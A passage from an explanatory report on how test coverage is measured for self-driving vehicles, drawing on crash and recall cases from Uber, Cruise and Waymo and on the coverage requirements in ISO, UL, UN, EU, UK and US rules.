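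### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the ADS had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was then roughly 110 metres from her, several times the distance it needed to stop. But the ADS never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown where she was going.

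Uber's engineers had not designed the ADS to allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. This makes the crash the clearest known case of a behaviour missing from the list. A tester who took a list of pedestrian behaviours from the same design could have tested only people on crossings and still reported 100 per cent coverage. A list drawn from crash records would probably have included the missing behaviour, since pedestrians often cross elsewhere.

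The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. A missing cell was therefore only part of the explanation, and the operator was there because the developer expected the ADS to make mistakes. Uber suspended its road tests until December 2018.

A more recent failure may belong in the same group. Police in California sometimes run a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls finding the manoeuvre confusing the first time but staying behind the police car. In November 2026 a Waymo vehicle on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break and, as Rivers reports, briefly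 drove onto the shoulder. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Waymo had never tested a traffic break or had tested one and found that its vehicles usually waited.

### Familiar behaviours in an unfamiliar order

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise said in its recall filing that the ADS had mistaken the impact for a side impact. The company recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

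Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions. A test suite could cover both "collision with a pedestrian" and "pull over after a collision" without ever running one after the other. Sequence coverage would expose that gap, but the coverage list would also need to include the pedestrian's position. Moving off is safe if the pedestrian is on the pavement, but the order of manoeuvres is the same wherever the pedestrian is.

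Waymo's trouble with school buses also came from two behaviours that make sense separately. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until it is ready to move. Waymo's software also tries not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two behaviours conflicted only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend. After that, a vehicle yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and drove on.

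In the first known case, on 22 September, a vehicle slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

A simulated test that ended once the vehicle had stopped, or that checked only for collisions, would have missed this fault. To catch it, a test has to continue until the bus retracts its arm and place the vehicle where it might seem to be blocking the bus. The tester also has to repeat the test whenever the prediction software changes, because passes from July were poor evidence about the vehicles on the road in late September.

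One of the two recalls in November 2026 concerned a police officer's signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Waymo vehicle followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily hid the officer and a collision occurred. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A test run with the officer in plain view would fill the cell "officer directs traffic", but to find the fault, a tester would have to hide the officer after the signal, so that the vehicle must act on a signal it can no longer see. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

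The missing combination can also be in another vehicle's appearance. The 444-vehicle recall came after two Waymo vehicles hit the same pickup, minutes apart, in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Tow trucks and pickups are both common, so a grid that listed them separately would have looked well covered. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions.

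Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an incident on 20 April 2026 in which an empty vehicle, on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross. The vehicle slowed down but did not stop. The defect concerns only higher-speed roads, which suggests that the response to water depended on the type of road. If so, a flooding test on a quiet street would have been misleading about how the vehicle would behave on a faster road.

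Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a permanent remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) in this way is a reasonable emergency measure because it reduces the vehicles' exposure to floods. Flooded roads still need a cell in the test coverage grid, as snow does, because a forecast can miss a flood.

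### Known hazards and fixes that did not hold

Developers sometimes know about a failure well before they correct it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers across the road. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None injured anyone. The fault lay in how the vehicles detected or responded to the barriers.

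Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened its inquiry in May 2024. It improved the software in stages and had a much better version on every vehicle by 26 December. In May 2025 it recalled the old software, which had run on 1,212 vehicles. For at least part of this period, then, the behaviour was on somebody's list. A coverage percentage would not have revealed the problem, because failed runs fill cells too. (Waymo had meanwhile recalled 672 vehicles after one hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The remedy, as Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) indicates, changed the map as well as the software.)

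Closed freeway lanes gave Waymo more trouble. The table combines the account in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later reports.

| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures |
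| 18 May | Seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began a software update on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three vehicles entered a coned-off construction closure | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November; Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

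Waymo attributed the May failures to vehicles not recognising the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding something else, or both. The June remedy, which covered 3,871 vehicles, was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other freeway hazards and slow the vehicle down when it might be in one. A simulation with clear cones and an otherwise empty road can test recognition, but testing how the vehicle weighs hazards requires adding another hazard that makes the closed lane look safer.

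Engineers who repair a fault replay the recorded failures, and the repaired software should pass those. Treating those passes as evidence about other closures relies on the uniformity hypothesis. The Phoenix vehicles drove past signs on a ramp, while the Bay Area ones crossed a line of cones from the next lane, so a single cell called "freeway construction" would have merged two rather different tasks. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

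According to the recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". It may not have been meant to change how the vehicles handle a closed lane. In that case, they would encounter closed lanes less often but be just as likely to fail when they did. Three days after the update, three vehicles entered a closed lane. Claims Journal reports that Waymo was still working on the permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

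The school-bus correction is also in doubt. NHTSA began investigating after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). More cases soon emerged. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 violations recorded by the school district in Austin, Texas, and six recorded by schools in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a vehicle stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street.

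In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix, but it has not yet determined why. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public version of the filing hides the total number of incidents, and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

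The statement that "most" incidents came after the correction is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and the period afterwards is much longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in those two months and 60 in the following ten. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 6, so the correction would have helped considerably but not removed the problem. If the fleet also grew, the improvement per mile would be even larger. The later incidents could also have a different cause from the one Waymo repaired, in which case the original test would pass and a neighbouring cell would need attention.

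### One vehicle and many

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo vehicles stalled at junctions. Waymo said a few days after the outage that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had driven through more than 7,000 of them that day, but that a vehicle sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to the company, so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* instead attributes the stalls to the vehicles being unable to operate without working signals.

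Tests of a single vehicle would miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a vehicle reaches a dark traffic signal every five minutes and asks a remote worker for confirmation at one in ten, and each worker can answer two requests a minute. With one vehicle on the road, a request arrives every 50 minutes and gets an immediate answer. With 500 vehicles, ten requests arrive each minute. Four workers can answer only eight, so the queue grows by about two vehicles a minute at first, and within half an hour dozens of vehicles are waiting at junctions.

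In this example, the cell for "dark traffic signal" would be full, and the vehicle would have passed. But the grid does not include the number of vehicles that need help at the same moment. A developer could test that without a detailed driving simulator, by sending a surge of artificial requests to the remote workers. In response, Waymo gave its vehicles information about power cuts, so that they could go through more junctions without asking for help, and revised a confirmation procedure it had set up when the fleet was smaller.

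A case does not belong in this group just because several vehicles failed on the same day. The seven vehicles that entered construction lanes on 18 May ran the same software and met similar closures, so each could have failed on its own, and a test with one vehicle could have found the fault. The same is true of the two that hit the towed pickup. Such clusters still matter because one untested behaviour can affect many vehicles on the road before anyone intervenes.

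### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Investigators and journalists write about the school buses that a robotaxi passed, and hardly ever about the ones it stopped for. A collection of cases therefore cannot show how often a fleet fails. It also cannot show which developer tests best. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, but Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A company with 50 vehicles would have far fewer chances to encounter a traffic break.

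A crash does not always indicate a testing gap. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Until they establish when the vehicle could first have detected the child and how it responded, nobody can say whether better testing would have prevented the collision.

Crash rates take into account the miles driven without a crash. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's figures of 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries. Rivers cites a later Waymo figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Waymo calculates these figures itself, so their reliability depends on its method.

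Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a detailed comparison with human drivers in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove with nobody at the wheel. They counted crashes per mile, regardless of who was at fault. They took human crash rates from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, then adjusted them for unreported crashes and for the particular streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

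Only very large errors in the human benchmark could explain differences this large, so they are good evidence that the vehicles injured people less often than human drivers would have on those roads. However, the comparison covered only surface streets, so it gives no information about closed freeway lanes. It also covered too few miles to compare deaths. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below that average.

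The rate of injury crashes can be low despite serious gaps in coverage, because it excludes many of the failures described above. The 16 collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, and the 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 involved no collision.

Even a gap in test coverage that causes injuries may barely affect the total number of injury crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 300 injury crashes over a fleet's mileage and the fleet has 60, a reduction of 80 per cent. If an untested behaviour causes three more, the reduction is still 79 per cent.

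The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that a particular failure is harmless. With no collisions in 11 closed-lane incidents, the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate would be 24 per cent per incident if the incidents were independent. Three of them happened on the same day, so the true bound is higher. The DMV acted before anyone was injured because construction workers were present in those lanes.

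A rate for each behaviour would be more useful here than one for all crashes. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses illegally. To compare Waymo's vehicles with those drivers, the board needs to know how many stopped buses the vehicles encountered. The 19 violations in Austin would be about 1 in 50 if the vehicles had encountered 1,000 stopped buses, and about 1 in 5,000 if they had encountered 100,000. Waymo's vehicles record their surroundings, so the company could count those encounters and publish the rate before and after each software release.

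## Coverage in standards, approval rules and company safety cases

A developer that wants permission to run driverless vehicles usually has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer uses coverage to argue that it has tested enough. As of December 2026, several of the main standards and rules call for developers to justify their coverage, but none sets a minimum percentage.

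### Voluntary standards

ISO 21448 (2022) is about harm that a vehicle can cause even when every part works as designed, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from its cameras. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make the known hazardous ones safe, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose their own validation targets, have to justify their use of simulation, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. A coverage percentage can support the work on known scenarios, but it leaves out unknown ones. In a 2018 draft of the standard, the University of York found no clear guidance on how to define scenarios.

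ISO 34502 (2022) describes a process for choosing scenarios and, according to the review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, emphasises perception, planning and control functions. A developer following the standard tries to show that the ADS avoids reasonably foreseeable and preventable crashes. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets the same requirement. Applying either document means deciding which events are foreseeable. The review describes how Nakamura and colleagues fitted a distribution to recorded cut-ins and treated the range containing 99 per cent of it as foreseeable.

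The choice of range sets the denominator for coverage. Suppose a tester describes a cut-in by its speed, gap and sideways movement, and takes the middle 99 per cent of each. If the three are independent, about 97 per cent of real cut-ins (0.99³) fall inside all three ranges. A suite could then cover the whole foreseeable range and still leave out 3 cut-ins in every 100, including those with the shortest gaps. De Gelder and Op den Camp offer two alternatives, one that doesn't assume independence and one that models the extreme values separately. Either would change the range, but somebody would still have to choose how rare an event must be before the developer can leave it out.

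ISO 34505 (2025) goes from evaluating scenarios to generating test cases. Both ISO 34505 and ISO 34502 cover testing before release, whereas ISO/TS 5083 (2025) also gives guidance for after deployment. The scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* exempts any ADS already in operation or development when the document was published, which includes most of the robotaxis now on the road.

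UL 4600, an American standard, lists topics that a developer's safety case must address, including the ODD, test coverage, confidence in tools such as simulators, and measurements from vehicles in service. An independent assessor then checks the argument. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, so if a test suite covers 80 per cent of its cells, the assessor has to judge whether the missing 20 per cent matters.

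### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. One text, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, which doesn't approve vehicles before sale.

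Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so manufacturers do not have to comply with it. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries in the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, and it will become law after six months, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The regulation makes coverage an explicit part of the approval decision. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. A manufacturer must explain how its tests give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used. The assessor then checks whether the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads are enough to support the safety case. The text doesn't define "reasonable" as a number, and the manufacturer proposes both the measure and the target.

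According to an annex, coverage can be measured on the scenarios used in the tests and also on the behavioural competencies that the ADS demonstrates in them. Foretellix, which sells tools for both, presents this as a requirement to measure both, but the words it quotes, "can be", sound more like permission. The difference matters for the left turn because a manufacturer that measures only scenarios could count every run in which an oncoming car appears, while one that also measures competencies would have to show that its vehicle yielded.

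Foretellix also concludes that miles driven are no longer evidence. That goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, because real-world testing is one of the three sources of evidence the assessor combines.

Combining coverage from simulation, track and road tests can hide how the manufacturer reached the total. Suppose simulation fills 95 of 100 cells, track tests fill 15 and road tests fill 30, but only two of the track and road cells are missing from the simulated set. Combined coverage is 97 per cent, but a manufacturer with the same simulations and no track or road tests would still score 95 per cent. Separate figures are much more useful to the assessor because they show how many cells depend entirely on the simulator. The draft rules require evidence that a simulator is credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the parallel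 global text, says authorities may also ask for more tests.

The UN forum's approach leaves much to the assessor's judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the Japanese co-chair of the working group on automated driving told the forum in March that the draft rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Results from fixed tests would be easier to compare between manufacturers, but developers could tune their vehicles to pass them.

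A guidance document will explain how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it as due before the forum in November 2026, with a possible vote in March 2027. If both timetables hold, the regulation will be in force for about two months before the guidance is final.

In an April 2026 proposal for the guidance, the European Commission suggested judging coverage by the operating environment, behavioural competencies, types of scenario, rules of the road, and the links between these four. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), acknowledges in a footnote that none of the four is enough alone. Covering the links is by far the most work. If each list has ten items, there are 40 single items but 600 pairs of items from different lists. Ten tests, each using one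 item from every list, could include all 40 items but only 60 of the pairs, or 10 per cent.

A second Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they ran. It also removes references to statistical methods for judging sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The deleted passage mentioned numbers of users, so it may have concerned trials with people more than simulated runs. Either way, an assessor would have less basis for judging a manufacturer's claim that three runs per cell are enough.

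SAE International, the engineering body, proposed that assessors could request tests of situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could also vary the starting conditions of existing tests, including at the edge of the ODD and beyond it. This would directly check the uniformity hypothesis. If a vehicle passes the left turn with the oncoming car at 60 metres but fails at 55, and both distances are in the same cell, a single result does not hold for the whole cell.

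### Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Its annexes contain test scenarios (such as cut-ins), principles for judging whether a simulator is credible, and events that manufacturers must report once vehicles are in service. According to a recital, one of the regulation's aims is to let authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept "addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazard and risks". An interpretation document from the Commission's Joint Research Centre includes guidance on generating scenarios and on coverage.

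A note in the 2022 EU regulation suggests an indicative risk target of one death per 10 million hours of operation for bringing a vehicle to market. A coverage percentage can't be converted into that figure. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer relying only on driving data would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the target.

An amendment in March 2026 made the rules more specific for automated valet parking (AVP), in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle with this feature. In return, the tests "shall include all AVP functions", which is as close as any of these rules comes to requiring 100 per cent coverage of a list. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a set in the regulation, and the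 approval authority sets the pass criteria and can request more scenarios.

One of the tests shows that even a complete list can depend on the manufacturer's choices. The tester puts the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path in each of eight places, where applicable, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car has to stop each time. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. If a car could not detect a crawling child, the manufacturer could in principle specify a standing child and pass in all eight places. The regulation separately requires the car to avoid every collision with road users in its path, so the authority could object on those grounds, but only if it thought to consider a crawling child.

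In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. The Act contains no coverage measure or method for validating a simulator. Those details are left to regulations and guidance under the Act. The government has been aiming to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

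The United States has no federal approval step at which anyone would examine coverage. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, most of which are about equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with an ADS. The agency also requires reports of crashes involving an ADS, and in 2026 asked to renew that requirement for three years in a shorter form. Those reports need not include a vehicle that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything.

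NHTSA (2026) also asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, to help form the US position and decide how the regulation might relate to domestic rules. A country that votes for a global regulation must put it through its own rulemaking process, but can still decide not to adopt it.

| Document | What the developer has to cover | Minimum coverage | Simulators | Monitoring in service |
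|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Known scenarios, plus a search for unknown hazards | Developer sets targets | Developer justifies their use | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Whatever the safety case needs, including the ODD | None | Developer justifies their use | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | The ODD and its boundaries | "Reasonable"; manufacturer sets targets | Must be credible | Yes |
| EU 2022/1426, as amended | Relevant scenarios; all functions for valet parking | No percentage | Must be credible | Yes |
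| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not specified in the Act | None | Not specified in the Act | Yes |
| US federal rules | Nothing specified | None | Nothing specified | Crash reports |

### What researchers can offer the assessor

An assessor who has to decide whether coverage is "reasonable" might look for an accepted method in the research. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a review written for this purpose, sorts the available measures into six types. It was part of SUNRISE, a European project that built a safety assessment process on an earlier UN method.

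| Type | What it measures | In the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario description has the details it needs | Does it give the oncoming car's speed? |
| Coverage | How much of the ODD a set of scenarios addresses | Are there left turns at night and in rain? |
| Criticality | How dangerous a scenario is | How many seconds remain before a collision? |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ | Do 50 tests all use the same gap? |
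| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs on real roads | How often does a waiting bus block the view? |
| Complexity | How hard a scenario is for the driver or the ADS | How many road users must the vehicle watch? |

In the SUNRISE process, testers use coverage to choose scenarios and to check the finished set, developers cite it in the safety case, and auditors can use it to examine how the manufacturer chose its tests. Weighting scenarios by exposure can make common ones count for more. The last step turns all this evidence into a single pass or fail. The review assigns no scenario metric directly to that step, so the process doesn't specify how 90 per cent coverage, for example, should affect the decision.

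De Gelder and colleagues find no single measure that captures any of the six types. For coverage alone, some measures have no upper limit, others approach 100 per cent only with infinite data, and others can reach it in practice. Completeness has hardly any measures. One group treats it as a yes-or-no question of whether the list captures all relevant driving situations "adequately", but doesn't explain what would be adequate.

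They also call for more work to validate the measures with real-world data. A developer can calculate all six without knowing whether higher scores go with fewer crashes on the road. Experiments with seeded faults begin to address this question for coverage, but the faults in the two York experiments were too easy to find to answer it.

The other large gap is how to combine measures, because improving one can make another worse. If a tester adds many rare and difficult left turns, the suite becomes more diverse but less representative of ordinary traffic. An average would hide this. A suite that scores 95 for diversity and 55 for representativeness averages the same as one that scores 75 for both, although the first is better for finding faults and the second for estimating how often they occur.

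In their review *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2020) collected 125 publications up to August 2019 and found 26 that used some form of coverage to test autonomous systems.

| Kind of coverage | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 12 | 46% |
| Scenarios | 8 | 31% |
| Situations | 6 | 23% |

The shares are approximate, since one publication moves them by about four percentage points. In 12 of the 26, the researchers never named a coverage criterion, so Tahir and Alexander had to infer it. The collection also extends beyond cars, with a thesis on docking spacecraft, for example. Requirements coverage was the most common kind, even though it misses any behaviour that nobody wrote a requirement for.

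Of the 26 publications, 23 used only simulation, two combined it with hardware and one used hardware alone. Tahir and Alexander found the simulators generally crude and scored the publications lower for rigour, practicality and discussion of limits than for clarity. These figures are more than seven years old, so they are weak evidence of how developers test now, but they help to explain why regulators writing rules in the following years had no established coverage measure to adopt.

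### What companies publish

Waymo has published more about its methods than most developers. Kusano and colleagues at the company described its collision avoidance testing in 2022. Waymo collects scenarios in which another road user creates a sudden conflict, drawing on human crash data, its test driving and expert knowledge of the ODD. It then simulates how the ADS responds and compares the resulting collisions and serious injuries with those for a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the conflict.

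In this argument, coverage depends on the scenario database. Kusano and colleagues argue that repeated searches and more than ten years of road testing make the database converge on a representative set for a given ODD. This is a sensible way to build a list, and using three sources protects against gaps in any one of them. The pass criterion is also much more demanding than "no collision", because the vehicle must do at least as well as an attentive person would have.

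However, outsiders cannot easily check convergence because Waymo has not released the database or the individual results. Without them, nobody else can calculate a Good-Turing estimate of what the database is missing. Convergence in Phoenix would also be weak evidence about a city with snow.

The method is deliberately limited to conflicts that others start. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane creates the problem itself, so even full coverage of this database would not address those failures. Waymo's wider safety case includes other methods, such as long simulated drives that estimate how often different events would occur. A reader given a single coverage figure would need to know which method produced it.

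Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, has published the structure of its safety case. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Each breaks down into narrower claims that need evidence. Coverage belongs mostly under "proficient", where the company has to show that the ADS can handle its routes. The public framework doesn't include the test results, scenario lists or number of runs.

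While preparing its first driverless route, Aurora also reported an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", a weighted percentage showing how many of its safety-case claims about the driving system were complete. Such a figure tracks progress through the company's own list of claims, which is easy to confuse with test coverage. Suppose a safety case has 100 equally weighted claims, and one of them is that the tests cover the ODD sufficiently. Completing that claim adds one percentage point, whether the company required 70 per cent coverage or 99 per cent. At 98 per cent readiness, two claims are still incomplete, and they could be the most important ones.

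Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, because a full scenario database is expensive to build and a competitor could use it. A developer could still publish the number of cells, where they came from, which ones are empty and how many runs each cell has, without revealing the scenarios.

### A coverage claim, step by step

Suppose a developer tells an approval agency that its tests cover 97 per cent of the driving behaviours in its ODD (the numbers in this example are invented). To support a conclusion about safety, the developer has to supply each of the following steps.

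| Step | What the developer should state | What can go wrong if it gives only "97 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
| List and source | 400 cells, from crash records, recorded traffic and traffic law | The list may omit pedestrians away from crossings |
| Exclusions | 40 cells removed: 25 impossible and 15 outside the ODD, with a reason for each | The developer may have deleted cells because they were hard to fill |
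| Occurrence | Recordings show the behaviour in 349 of the remaining 360 cells | The script may have requested behaviour that never happened |
| Runs per cell | 300 independent runs in each filled cell | There may be one run per cell |
| Pass criteria | No collision, no traffic offence, no forced hard braking; every run passed | Failed runs may count as covered |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle meets each cell, per mile | The missing cells may be common ones |
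| Simulator | Track repeats of a random sample, including runs that passed | The simulator may hide failures |
| Software | The release that the developer tested, and what has changed since | The results may describe an older vehicle |

The percentage comes from the list, exclusions and occurrence steps, which give 349 ÷ 360, or 97 per cent. If the agency rejected all 40 exclusions, and none of those cells had a test, coverage would fall to 349 ÷ 400, or 87 per cent. The other steps don't affect the percentage, so two developers can both report 97 per cent with very different evidence.

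The list is the hardest step to support. The American behaviour lists can help start it, but the University of York notes that NHTSA itself called its competencies necessary but "by no means sufficient" for driving in public. York's guidance recommends building the list by a systematic method, having people with different experience review it, and checking it against recordings from vehicles in operation. Even VVM, a large German research project on automated driving, left part of this step to judgement. In its position paper (VVM, 2023), the project describes an argument that scenarios cover the ODD, but acknowledges that the concepts behind it are "not fully formalized".

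Once the list is set, the strength of the developer's claim depends on the number of runs. If the vehicle passes all 300 independent runs in a cell, sampled in realistic proportions, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate in that cell is 1 per cent. If it meets that cell once every 1,000 miles, the bound is one such failure per 100,000 miles. From a single run per cell, the developer could infer almost nothing about how often the vehicle would fail on the road.

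These bounds apply to one cell at a time. Across 349 cells, a few could have failure rates above 1 per cent and still pass all 300 runs by luck. A developer who wants to be 95 per cent sure about every filled cell at once can divide the 5 per cent chance of being misled among them:

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ = 0.05 ÷ 349, which gives n ≈ 880

The stronger claim needs about 307,000 runs in total, compared with 105,000 for the weaker one. A fast simulator can handle that many, but the validity of the result then depends almost entirely on the simulator step.

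The developer should either test the 11 empty cells or restrict the ODD so that the vehicle avoids them, provided that it can still stop safely if it meets one anyway. The claim should also come with an estimate of how often unlisted behaviours occur, because the 400 cells don't cover them.

After approval, the SUNRISE process also uses monitoring in service to check the safety case's assumptions, including exposure, or how often each situation occurs. Suppose the developer assumed that a waiting bus would hide an oncoming car once every 1,000 miles, but the fleet's recordings show it happening every 100. The upper bound on the failure rate for that cell rises from one per 100,000 miles to one per 10,000, while coverage stays at 97 per cent.
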